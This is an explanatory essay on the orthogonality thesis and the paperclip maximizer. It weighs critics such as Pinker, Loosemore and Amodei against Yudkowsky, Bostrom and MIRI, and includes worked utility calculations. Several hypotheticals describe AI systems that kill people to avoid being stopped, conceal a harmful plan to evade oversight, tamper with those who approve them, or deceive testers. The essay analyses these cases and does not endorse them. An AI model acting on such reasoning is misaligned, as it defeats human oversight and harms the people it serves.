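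The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximizer could not rise above its narrow outlook and choose something worthier. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had the goal of maximizing paperclips. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something better to do. He later admitted that this answer has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that an agent can have a permanent goal of making paperclips, which is part of what his opponents dispute.

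An agent's present goal can also favor changing that goal. A stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maximizer adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, and promise to maintain a mountain of paperclips if it does. The paperclip maximizer would then switch goals because doing so would lead to more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, describes a more ordinary case. An AI promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. Alice foresees that the AI will gain nothing by rewarding her once she has done so, and she treats it badly. The AI would do better if it could visibly change its goals so that it hated breaking promises.

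Such changes make sense only if the AI cares how others will treat it and those others can at least partly see its goals. An AI far more powerful than everyone around it would have little reason to make them. If many equally powerful AIs competed fiercely, Miller and colleagues think they might all end up with nearly the same goals. They present this as a counterexample to a strong form of orthogonality, the claim that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. The counterexample does not refute the weaker claim that each combination is possible in some environment. These AIs would also have adopted whatever goals helped them survive, without discovering which goals are good.

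Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, question whether an agent has to protect its goals. They argue that an agent can drop a goal without being irrational about means. Before it drops the goal, it can do everything the goal requires at that time. Afterwards it no longer has the goal, so it need not pursue it.

One critic answered with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose interest overnight and leave the wall unfinished. The critic argues that deciding not to press it is irrational, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one.

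Another commenter described the disagreement mathematically. Let sₜ be the state of the world at time t, and let Vₜ be the value function for the goal an agent has at time t, so V₀ represents its present goal. An agent that maximizes the expected sum of V₀(sₜ) judges the whole future by its present goal, so it has reason to protect that goal. An agent that maximizes the expected sum of Vₜ(sₜ) judges each moment by the goal it will have then, so it would want to switch immediately to a goal that is very easy to satisfy. The commenter expects people to build agents more like the first. One of the paper's authors replied that this is plausible, but that it is an extra assumption about AI systems and does not follow from instrumental rationality alone.

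In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires and found that instrumental rationality does bias them towards preserving those desires. But even if Southan and colleagues are right, their argument only removes a reason for an AI to keep a bad goal, without giving it a reason to adopt a good one.

### The moral realist argument

Moral realists think that there are objective moral truths. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023), in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, argues from this view against orthogonality in three steps:

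1. Some things, such as pleasure, are objectively worth pursuing, and paperclips are not.
2. A sufficiently intelligent AI would discover this.
3. It would then pursue what is worth pursuing.

Bentham's Bulldog is about 85% confident in moral realism and gives the orthogonality thesis about 50% credence, but still puts the chance that AI ends humanity at about 8%. The blogger argues against Bostrom using Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. On this view, if the man were fully rational, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad pain is, and a superintelligence would likewise see that paperclips aren't worth pursuing.

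The second step is somewhat persuasive. An AI that took over the world would need to know calculus, and would understand that there cannot be married bachelors. If it could grasp such abstract truths, it is unclear why its reasoning would fail only about morality. Bentham's Bulldog adds that being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximizer proves little. People can also imagine a being that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which it rejects, but nobody should expect a superintelligence to be like that.

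A commenter replied that reasoning leads a thinker towards more coherent beliefs, but that many different sets of beliefs are coherent, and a coherent set of false moral beliefs may look no different from the true one. Bentham's Bulldog answered that reasoning can also reveal new truths.

Häggström identifies nearly the same requirements. There must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn it, and learning it must compel the agent to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He concedes that if it holds, most of his argument that a paperclip maximizer would keep its goal fails. He doubts that it holds, and argues that some risk remains as long as we are unsure.

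Dung focuses on the step from moral knowledge to motivation. *Moral internalism* is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has a reason, or is motivated, to do it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. The survey figures don't show how many held both views, and Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists also believe only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

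Dung argues that even the strongest version of internalism would not make a superintelligence safe. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and give wise advice, yet feel no motivation to do what is right. Strong internalists do not deny that such a person could exist, but they say that she isn't sincerely judging anything to be wrong and may only be using moral words as other people use them. Similarly, a superintelligence could declare that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Strong internalists would say that it had not made a sincere moral judgment, but that would not stop it from killing people.

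Defenders of the third step therefore need the stronger claim that moral truths would motivate any mind that can predict and plan as well as a superintelligence. Yudkowsky uses the term "universalist moral internalism" for the view that what is right must motivate everyone who understands it, and he agrees that orthogonality contradicts this view. To establish it, a realist would have to show that an agent unmoved by morality must also be worse at something else, such as designing machines or predicting what people will do.

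Even if the whole argument succeeds, people might not survive. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about the possibility that pleasure is the only thing that matters morally. A superintelligence that acted on this might convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure. Bostrom proposed a compromise in which humans would keep the Milky Way. Bentham's Bulldog writes that if killing us were objectively good, we should not try to prevent it.

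### Values that develop with intelligence

Other critics look at how minds become intelligent. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond well to evidence and learning to respond well to moral considerations may depend on each other. Railton draws partly on evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, it might be hard to remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its ability to solve problems, and dangerous goals would be less likely. His view is compatible with Bostrom's thesis because he does not claim that every superintelligence must be moral.

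Francis Heylighen goes further in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, arguing that an agent with one rigid goal, such as making paperclips, could not be flexible enough to deal with a complex environment. In his view, living things evolved internal substitutes for natural selection. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. These mechanisms also direct attention to what matters, and Heylighen thinks any intelligence in the real world needs something similar to avoid the *frame problem*, the impossibility of examining everything that might be relevant. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30^60, or roughly 4 × 10^88, possible sequences.

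This is an objection to the orthogonality thesis itself, because if Heylighen is right, a great many goals are incompatible with high intelligence in any physically possible agent. But he would have to show that an agent cannot decide what is relevant by asking what helps with its goal. Chess is an awkward example for him, because programs such as AlphaZero play it at a superhuman level without examining every sequence of moves. They have learned which moves are promising, judging only by what helps them win. A paperclip maximizer could similarly learn to attend to whatever affects paperclips. Yudkowsky notes that it could do excellent science without any curiosity, as long as it understood that the results would be useful later.

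Heylighen can reply that the real world is much less predictable than a chessboard. He argues that people cope with it because they have many conflicting values, and a new situation can change which one they act on, as when a hunter hears a twig crack, stops hunting and flees. But a machine with a single final goal could also have thousands of instrumental goals and switch between them as circumstances changed. Heylighen would need to show that such a machine could not cope as well as people do.

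He would also need to show that the values an intelligent agent acquires must be good. His own account of evolution suggests otherwise, since he says natural selection promotes selfishness, and he traces wars and coups to an instinct for dominance. He expects AI to be different because people select it for usefulness and train it on human writing. That is a reason for optimism about particular ways of building AI, but it does not show that intelligence itself requires good values.

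Dung thinks that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, a critic must show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. He sees some evidence against such a need in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Engineers can train such systems to pursue almost any reward very competently, including pointless ones. But he leaves open whether training with almost any reward could also produce the much broader abilities of a superintelligence.

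The truth might also lie between the two extremes. Häggström, developing a suggestion by Armstrong, imagines an AI's goal moving through a space of possible goals as the AI reflects. The goal could settle almost anywhere if orthogonality is true, and would always settle on the one correct morality if the Moral Realism Tall Order is true. In between, there could be a limited number of goals on which it could settle, some good for people and some terrible. Designers would then have to start the AI with a goal that would lead to a good one.

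## The paperclip maximizer taken literally

The paperclip maximizer is probably the best-known example in the debate over AI risk, and many people reject the risk argument because they find the example absurd. They object that nobody would ask a superintelligence for unlimited paperclips, or that a sophisticated machine would care about more than one thing. Both objections may be correct, but they count against the argument only if it depends on those details. Whether it does is harder to settle because Yudkowsky and Bostrom both used the example in 2003 and may have meant different things by it.

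### Origin and purpose

In a March 11, 2003 message to the Extropians, a mailing list about future technology, Yudkowsky described the kind of hostile AI that disturbed him. It was "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips", with no other qualities to soften it. He added that this seems stupid to us only because of our own moral makeup.

Bostrom used the paperclip example twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He first used it to show that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence might want only to serve humanity, with no wish to be free, or it might have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change it. Later in the paper, he explained that well-meaning programmers could create such a machine if they "make a big mistake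 in designing its goal system". The machine would then turn the Earth, and then growing parts of space, into paperclip factories.

It is unclear who first thought of the paperclip maximizer. Editors of the wiki on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, originally credited Bostrom, then conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and finally a message by Yudkowsky.

The *Paperclip maximizer* entry on Arbital, an online reference work, uses the machine to illustrate both of Bostrom's theses. The machine keeps a goal that people consider worthless, and it seeks matter, energy, scientific knowledge and spacecraft to achieve it. It could destroy people along the way without malice.

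Paperclips suited this purpose because they are dull. The Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* explains that nobody is likely to build such a machine, and paperclips seem harmless and stir little emotion. If the example had been an AI that wanted to win wars, readers could have blamed the danger on the goal.

### A forecast of an accident in a factory

Some versions of the story can be read as predictions about actual paperclip companies. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, writes that a superintelligence might want only paperclips "if some enterprising paperclip company" happened to discover how to build real AI. A reader may reply that paperclip companies do not do advanced AI research, and that the staff would notice the problem long before the machine turned the Eiffel Tower into paperclips.

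Supporters of the risk argument agree that companies are unlikely to build a literal paperclip maximizer. Arbital's entry on "paperclip" says that the popular press has distorted the example into a story about a factory, and that the AI in such a factory is unlikely to be a frontier research system. TDWI's *The Thought Experiment Behind AI Alignment* (2026), an explainer for people who work with data, also says that nobody is expected to build a machine with this literal goal.

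The factory comes from Bostrom, not from journalists. *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI designed to manage production in a factory and given the final goal of maximizing the manufacture of paperclips. Bostrom uses it to illustrate a type of failure in which a machine turns everything it can reach into infrastructure for its goal. Readers who remember the factory misread him only if they take it to be a premise of his argument, so that he must be wrong if no paperclip company ever builds a superintelligence.

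We can check whether a detail is a premise by changing it and seeing whether the reasoning still works. The Alignment Forum entry replaces paperclips with the elimination of cancer, a goal that a hospital or a government might choose. A machine could achieve this by instantly vaporizing all humans. The entry also mentions a machine that measures human happiness by counting smiles, and could increase the count by rearranging people's faces. Neither example involves a factory, but in both, a powerful machine pursues a goal that leaves out most of what people care about.

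These replacements make the story more plausible. One participant in a LessWrong discussion of the example argued that nobody would carelessly release an AI to maximize a quantity of physical objects, and that a bad mistake would more likely involve something such as "happiness". They also worried that readers who rightly dismiss the paperclip story may conclude that AI risk in general is not serious. That is a good reason to explain the argument with a different example, but it does not show that the reasoning fails.

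### An order carried out to excess

In another common version, the AI obeys an instruction too literally. *The Flaw in the Paperclip Maximizer Thought Experiment* retells it with a man named John, who asks his superintelligent AI, Mary, to get as many paperclips as she can. She empties his bank account, trades Bitcoin, opens factories, and finally kills everyone so that nobody can turn her off before she finishes. The post presents this as the usual telling and argues that it gives readers a misconception.

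Academic websites carry similar versions. The computer scientist Arun, in *Let's make paperclips!*, calls the example a thought experiment about "poorly specified" AI, in which someone gives a machine a single objective. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, an article on the website of CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, summarizes the story as "'Harmless' goal, bad programming, end of the human race." The apparent lesson is that people should word requests to a powerful machine very carefully.

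In October 2022, Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that the widespread version of the paperclip maximizer was a misunderstanding, and called the lesson people drew from it "false and not valuable". In that version, as he has described it, the first highly capable AI appears in a paperclip factory, carries out orders mechanically, and does what people had in mind "but too much of it". He says the intended point was that a superintelligence may most prefer a state of the world in which people would see very little value, even if they were as open-minded as possible about value.

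By April 2023, the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, had renamed its entry on the paperclip maximizer to "squiggle maximizer", meaning an AI whose goal is to make as many tiny molecular shapes as possible. Nobody would ask for squiggles, so the new name makes it harder to assume that the AI is following a foolish instruction. According to the entry, many people took the paperclip story to be about specification failure, but Yudkowsky has since said that he meant inner misalignment. In his version, people try to give the AI some other goal, and training leaves it with one that looks completely arbitrary to them.

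The choice between these versions affects how one would address the danger. If the danger comes from the request, a better request might prevent it. But if a system trained to find the exits of mazes has learned to pursue green arrows instead, rewording the request will not help, because its makers never asked for green arrows.

Yudkowsky's account of what he originally meant is hard to confirm. In his 2003 message, he says the AI's goal only seems stupid to us, which is a point about orthogonality, but the sentences people quote from the message do not explain how the AI acquired the goal. The wiki's editors first wrote that inner misalignment was "the originally intended lesson", then later made the sentence more cautious by writing that Yudkowsky "has since stated" this.

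Arbital's entry on "paperclip" gives a wider range of causes. Its hypothetical examples include a research AI that did not keep the utility function its makers thought they had given it, and one whose makers had badly specified the rule for learning values, which is a specification failure. Nobody was trying to get paperclips in either case.

Bostrom's wording supports the literal reading more than Yudkowsky's does. In 2003, Bostrom blamed a mistake in designing the goal system, without saying whether the programmers wanted paperclips. He then described a superintelligence that creates a false utopia, and warned that we should be "careful about what we wish for". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the makers of the factory AI give it paperclips as a final goal. Telling the story as a request gone wrong is therefore reasonably faithful to that book, though not to what Yudkowsky says he meant.

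Even so, Bostrom's machine is not simply too obedient. A machine that mechanically carried out orders would stop if John shouted "Stop!" Mary kills him because she wants the paperclips and his order to stop would get in the way. She got her goal from the request, but by the end she no longer takes orders from anyone.

Replacing "as many as you can" with a fixed number would not necessarily remove the danger. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it could still assign a tiny probability to having hallucinated the work or having false memories of it. More checking would make success slightly more certain, so the AI might always expect more utility from building more counting equipment than from stopping.

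A deadline might remove this incentive. If the goal is to have made a million paperclips by midnight, nothing the AI does after midnight can affect whether it succeeded. It could still do harm before midnight, but it would have no reason to spend centuries recounting the paperclips. People who read the example as advice about requests are therefore right that limits on a goal can matter a great deal.

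Petersen shows how hard it would be to specify even the paperclip goal exactly. He asks whether staples count, or paperclips that would snap at once, or ones only 20 nanometers long that could never hold paper. A company that really wanted paperclips might get a universe of microscopic clips, hardly different from squiggles. Petersen adds that the machine would be much less threatening if paperclips had to have a real chance of being useful, since someone would then need to have paper to clip.

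A machine clever enough to take over the world would presumably know what John meant, but whether it would care is a separate question.

### A machine obsessed with one thing

The machine Bostrom described in 2003 has paperclips as its "sole goal", and the NZ Herald quotes him describing a superintelligence "whose only goal" is paperclips. Readers may conclude that the risk argument applies only to an AI with a single goal. People have many goals, which usually stops them from sacrificing everything to one. An AI trained on the writing of millions of people might be restrained in the same way.

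Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made an objection of this kind in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, dates the essay to January 26, 2026. Amodei wrote that the view that AI will inevitably seek power and destroy humanity has a hidden assumption, that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it in a clean, consequentialist way. He wrote that Anthropic's researchers had found models to be far more psychologically complex, with a wide range of humanlike motivations picked up from human writing.

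The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, called this a common misconception and quoted his answer. Yudkowsky says he talked about a single-goal superintelligence only because it is easier to explain. One can then discuss how many paperclips an action will lead to, without adding up points for paperclips, staples, giant mechanical clocks and a hundred other things. He claims the results would be the same with 100 goals.

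Yudkowsky also imagines an alien that cares only about arranging specks of dust in heaps, each with a prime number of specks. Humans care about friends, food, music and much else, but none of it involves prime-numbered heaps, and no argument from the alien would make us start building them. The alien would think we were obsessed with human things. Yudkowsky thinks an AI with many goals could be as uninterested in people as we are in those heaps.

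In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi calls Amodei's description a clear strawman and argues that power is useful for any goal that doesn't directly conflict with having it, whether the agent has one narrow goal or a complicated set. A commenter on the dispute defended Amodei, arguing that if an AI's goals become satisfied at different rates, it will end up using almost everything for the slowest one and so behave as if it had a single narrow goal. On this view, Amodei's main error was describing a conclusion of the argument as a hidden assumption.

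Amodei misread the argument on the number of goals, though Bostrom's phrase "sole goal" makes the mistake understandable. But Yudkowsky's answer addresses only the number of goals, and leaves open whether present models choose actions by comparing outcomes at all. Amodei still accepts a more moderate argument that some AI behavior will be both persistent and destructive, so systems that are intelligent, coherent and hard to control could be an existential danger.

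### A calculation with two goals

A small calculation can test whether extra goals would restrain a machine. Suppose an agent has 1,000,000 units of resources. It gives x units to people and uses y units for paperclips, and it wants to maximize

1000(1 − e^(−x)) + ln(1 + y), where x + y = 1,000,000.

The term for people rises quickly and then levels off. The first unit of resources adds about 632 points, the tenth adds less than 0.1, and the term never exceeds 1,000. The term for paperclips rises more and more slowly, but without limit. The first unit adds about 0.7 points, and the millionth adds about 0.000001.

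The agent does best when one more unit would be worth the same in either use. A little more for people is worth 1000e^(−x) per unit, and a little more for paperclips is worth 1/(1 + y), so the best division satisfies

1000e^(−x) = 1/(1 + y).

Since y is close to a million, e^x is close to 1,000 × 1,000,000, or 10^9, so x is about 20.7. People get 20.7 units, and the other 999,979.3 go to paperclips.

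Yudkowsky is right that a second goal does not limit how many resources the agent wants. This agent gets almost 99% of its points from people, yet it uses more than 99.99% of its resources for paperclips, because its concern for people takes so few resources to satisfy. Adding more goals that level off makes little difference. If the agent had 100 goals, made up of paperclips and 99 goals with the same formula as the one for people, those 99 would use about 2,051 units in total and paperclips would still get the remaining 997,949.

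But an agent that wanted only paperclips would leave the people nothing, while this one satisfies its concern for them almost completely. If 20 units are enough for everyone to live well, the second goal gives people good lives when they would otherwise go extinct. Bostrom made a related point in 2003 about how a friendly superintelligence should divide its benefits. If those benefits were vast enough, he wrote, "even a tiny share" would guarantee someone a very long and very good life.

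The LessWrong editors also came to distinguish these outcomes. They once wrote that an AI must have something close to human values "if it is not to destroy us". They later changed this to say that an AI with full power over the reachable universe must have such values to avoid destroying most of the future's potential from a human point of view. The agent in the calculation leaves people alive but still takes nearly all of that potential.

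The calculation assumes a consequentialist agent with a fixed utility function, which already controls all the resources and can use them at no cost. Its conclusions change if the details do:

| Version of the example | Units for people | Units for paperclips | How far the concern for people is satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.7 | 999,979 | Almost completely |
| Weight on people is 0.001 instead of 1,000 | 6.9 | 999,993 | 99.9% |
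| Weight on people is 0.001, and the paperclip term is y instead of ln(1 + y) | 0 | 1,000,000 | Not at all |
| Original, but each unit costs 0.001 points to acquire | 13.8 | 999 | Almost completely |

A weak concern for people can be enough for the agent to leave them something, provided it values each additional paperclip less than the last. If it values every paperclip equally, as Arbital's paperclip maximizer does, a weak concern leaves people with nothing. The effort of taking resources also matters, even when it is small. If the agent loses 0.001 points for each unit it takes, it stops after about 1,013 units and leaves almost all of the million, so the claim that it would take everything depends on how easily it could do so.

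The calculation also treats people as harmless to the agent. Even if a small concern for people takes few resources to satisfy, a small risk from them can outweigh it. Suppose the weight on people is 0.001, so they contribute about 0.001 points to the agent's total of 13.8. If sparing them created a 1 in 10,000 chance that they would stop the agent and leave it with no points, its expected loss would be about 0.0014 points. That is more than people contribute, so the agent would do better to get rid of them if it could do so safely.

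The agent would also have to care about the right thing and keep caring about it as the agent changed. An agent that cared about smiles could fully satisfy that concern while doing something horrible to people's faces.

Yudkowsky's main reply is that the AI would probably have no such concern. He says the argument relies on one idea, that the AI's goals don't include a universe full of happy beings who care about each other. He puts the probability that 100 uncontrolled goals would include this one at practically zero, and compares it to the chance that monkeys will type out Shakespeare in 100 tries instead of one. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AI is "overwhelmingly more likely" to kill everyone.

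The comparison with monkeys has the same weakness as other counting arguments, since it treats an AI's goals as if they were picked at random. Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that training on human writing makes human values much more likely. He answers that monkeys who typed letters in the combinations common in English would also be much more likely to produce Shakespeare, but would still almost certainly fail. This shows that an outcome can become much more likely and still be very improbable, but not how improbable it is that an AI trained on human writing would keep some concern for people. A concern much simpler than wanting a universe full of happy beings might be enough to keep people alive.

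## Whether a machine that understands us would do what we meant

The risk argument does not need the machine to misunderstand anything. Mary, the AI that kills John to protect her paperclip production, surely knows that he wouldn't want her to. Many critics find this incoherent because they think a machine clever enough to kill everyone would be too clever to misunderstand a simple request, but this is usually a misreading. Critics can, however, build a substantive objection on the fact that people now steer AI systems with instructions in ordinary language.

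### Too clever to misunderstand

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker calls stories like Mary's "self-refuting". His examples include an AI that floods a town because its goal is to maintain the water level behind a dam, and one that maximizes happiness by putting everyone on a dopamine drip. Pinker thinks such stories assume that people could be brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI, yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. He thinks they also assume that an AI could know how to rewire brains but make elementary mistakes about what people meant. In his view, interpreting a speaker's intentions is part of intelligence.

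*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) makes the second complaint at greater length. One document it criticizes, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests that a superintelligence programmed to maximize happiness might rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore writes that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this.

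He then tries to show that the machine would contradict itself. He argues that any real AI would know its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are vague and it has to cut its searches short. If the programmers told the AI that its plan to put everyone on a drip came from such an error, Loosemore argues, the story would make sense only if the AI replied, "I don't care." It would then be treating its conclusions as beyond question while knowing they might be wrong. He expects an intelligent machine to notice this contradiction and redesign itself.

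The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raised a similar objection in a debate with the AI researcher Stuart Russell. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, she said that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to do a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so it shouldn't be called superhuman. According to Towards Data Science's *Existential risk from AI*, she is also optimistic because she expects people to "socialize" AI systems, since they build them to be useful, and thinks intelligent systems will probably pick up common sense and ethics in the process. She accepts that an AI might still find dangerously creative ways to achieve its goals.

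### Knowing and caring

The standard reply is that the machine would know what people meant but would have no reason to act on it. Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave this reply in 2013, and people often quote it as "the genie knows, but doesn't care". A system's model of the world lets it predict things, including what its makers intended. Its goal determines how it uses those predictions, and making them more accurate does not change that goal.

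MIRI's 2017 research agenda uses human evolution to illustrate how a system could understand what it was meant to do without wanting to do it. Matthew Barnett quotes the passage in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only because it leads to reproduction. People who learn how this process shaped their desires still keep them, and do not decide that contraceptives are abhorrent.

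Bensinger argues that programmers could not reliably avoid the problem by giving the machine the goal of doing what they mean. He imagines programmers who write a goal into an early system, which then improves itself until it is superintelligent. The early system does not yet understand what "what we mean" refers to, so the programmers have to spell it out in code, and they may get it wrong. The superintelligence will later know exactly what they should have written, but it will still act on what they wrote.

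Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's explanation of why a system might acquire accurate beliefs more reliably than good goals. Yudkowsky writes that "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". For example, an AI that wrongly believes a drug is harmless will be surprised when patients fall ill. An AI that doesn't care whether patients fall ill can still predict their illness correctly, so no failed prediction will push it to start caring. People can correct it during training, but only in the situations they think to test.

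The distinction between beliefs and goals answers most of Loosemore's argument. A machine can doubt all its beliefs without doubting its goal, because a goal is not a claim that could turn out to be false. If its goal is to maximize some measure of happiness, it can agree that its programmers chose the wrong measure and still maximize it. It would contradict itself only if its goal were to carry out their intentions.

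Some of the texts Loosemore criticizes do encourage his reading. He quotes Muehlhauser and Helm's description of a "Golem Genie" that recognizes only precise specifications and acts in ways that violate common sense. The genie sounds like a machine that cannot understand ordinary speech.

Loosemore also discusses Yudkowsky's idea of adding code that checks the machine's goal against what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky approved of this but warned that a machine with the goal of maximizing the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to check with people before acting would rewire them first. He is right that the details matter. A machine whose only goal is to hear "yes" as often as possible has a reason to tamper with the people who answer, while a machine that takes no step without prior approval does not.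 But engineers would still have to build the second kind, because a machine would not work that way just by being intelligent.

Loosemore prefers a design in which many weak constraints jointly shape both thought and motivation, so that no single badly worded goal could take over. He points out that about seven billion people already have minds of this kind. Such a machine might well reject the jars. But people often understand perfectly what others want and do something else, so the design does not guarantee that a machine that understands us will obey us.

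Pinker draws the same distinction between knowing and wanting in his own essay, where he argues that intelligent robots would not automatically want to enslave us: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." By that reasoning, an AI could be smart enough to know that the townspeople don't want to drown and still not want to save them.

His objection about testing is substantive because it concerns what people will do. He expects engineers to develop AI gradually and test it before they rely on it. Tests should catch a machine that misunderstands its instructions, but they are less reliable against a scheming machine, which would know what the testers hope to see.

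### Russell's cancer cure

Russell's best-known example, which Thorstad quotes from Russell's 2019 book, is easy to mistake for a story about misunderstanding. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, because someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. Within hours, the system has read all the biomedical literature and thought of millions of compounds that might work. Within weeks, it has given every living person several tumors to test the compounds.

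The story begins with a request to a system that has read everything doctors have ever published, so a reader may naturally object that the system must have come across the idea that patients don't want tumors. MIRI's 2017 agenda has a similar example, in which a system steals resources and kidnaps test subjects to cure cancer, but it immediately adds that being able to work out the intended goal is not enough. Without that addition, readers have to realize for themselves that "ask" stands for giving the system an objective.

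Suppose a system understands people, but its only goal is to minimize the number of days until there is a cure for cancer. Ordinary trials would take 3,000 days, and giving everyone tumors would take 30. The system correctly predicts that people would hate the second plan. If the system tried it openly, there would be an 80% chance that people would stop it, which would delay the cure to 6,000 days. The expected wait would be 0.8 × 6,000 + 0.2 × 30 = 4,806 days, which is longer than ordinary trials would take, so the system runs the trials.

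Now suppose the system could hide the plan and reduce the chance of being stopped to 10%. The expected wait would be 0.1 × 6,000 + 0.9 × 30 = 627 days, and the system would give everyone tumors. It understands people equally well in both cases, but it uses this understanding only to predict whether they will stop it. If its objective were to do what people would approve of, the same understanding would lead it to reject the plan whether or not it could hide it.

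### Barnett's argument about specifying values

When Bensinger wrote his reply, nobody had a machine that understood ordinary speech well. Language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, have changed this. People give them instructions in plain English and usually get roughly what they intended. If a system understands what we mean before anyone gives it a goal, engineers might be able to use that understanding to define the goal.

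Barnett argued in 2023 that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. His claim is about the problem they called *value identification*, which is to specify a function that scores how good any outcome is and agrees closely with human judgment. People could use such a function openly, for example as the objective of another system, whereas an AI that merely understands our values might lie about them or stay silent. Barnett emphasizes that he is not accusing the researchers of thinking that AI would fail to understand human values.

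Barnett thinks GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, was already close to providing a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones, because it could judge outcomes described in text about as well as an average person. He does not claim that anyone has solved the separate problem of getting a powerful AI to care about that function. But he says the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had treated both problems as hard, and that the first now looks easier.

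Barnett's main example is a story from Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. A man in a wheelchair wants to save his mother from a burning building. He has a device that brings about any outcome he specifies, so he asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's center. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he adds a rule against explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality," Yudkowsky concludes. Barnett takes this to mean that the hard part is getting all of a person's judgments into the wish.

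Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because it complicates what people have to get into the AI's preferences, and the problem of getting anything into those preferences is unsolved. He compares progress on prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might use them, but the lack of them was never what kept people from building it. In May 2024 he added a note to the story complaining that people were misrepresenting it and pointing out that the device is not even an AI.

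The older texts support Yudkowsky on what a superintelligence would understand. The contraceptive example explicitly distinguished understanding from caring years before GPT-4. But the older texts also support Barnett's view that specifying values was considered a difficulty of its own. The same 2017 agenda says that writing out the operators' full intentions in machine-readable form is "implausible if not impossible", and suggests that a system could instead learn them from examples, much as it can learn to recognize cats. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human would not be easy. In a 2017 talk, he used the example of the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which floods a room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. He said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

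Soares also said in that talk that most of the critical work was in designing a good way for the AI to learn values and in correctly connecting what it learned to the part that chooses actions. This fits Barnett's claim that MIRI was worried about both problems, and conflicts with the simpler story that getting the AI to care was always the only hard part.

They also disagree about timing. Barnett cites a 2010 comment in which Yudkowsky praised someone else's remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to become so good with language so early. A defender of MIRI objected in the comments on Barnett's post that expecting this ability to come late is different from thinking it would solve much of the alignment problem. That is true, but Bensinger's 2013 reply depended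 on programmers having to fix the goal before the system understood them. If the system understands them first, programmers are in a better position than he described.

### Whether understanding can serve as the goal

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AI systems will end up with goals we would not want. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* questions the first premise of that argument because current systems learn human concepts such as honesty and harmlessness very early. The essay grants that a system could know what these words mean without being motivated to be honest or harmless. Still, engineers who want an honest system can now start with one that already has the concept of honesty.

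A commenter on Barnett's post suggested that a program could contain a short instruction to ask GPT what is good. A defender of MIRI's view answered that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up would be just as short, and nobody thinks that would solve the alignment problem. Others replied that the comparison is unfair, because a stranger on the phone would be much slower than the AI and know little about its situation, while engineers could build a language model into the AI itself. A built-in model would give more useful advice, but the AI would still need a reason to follow it.

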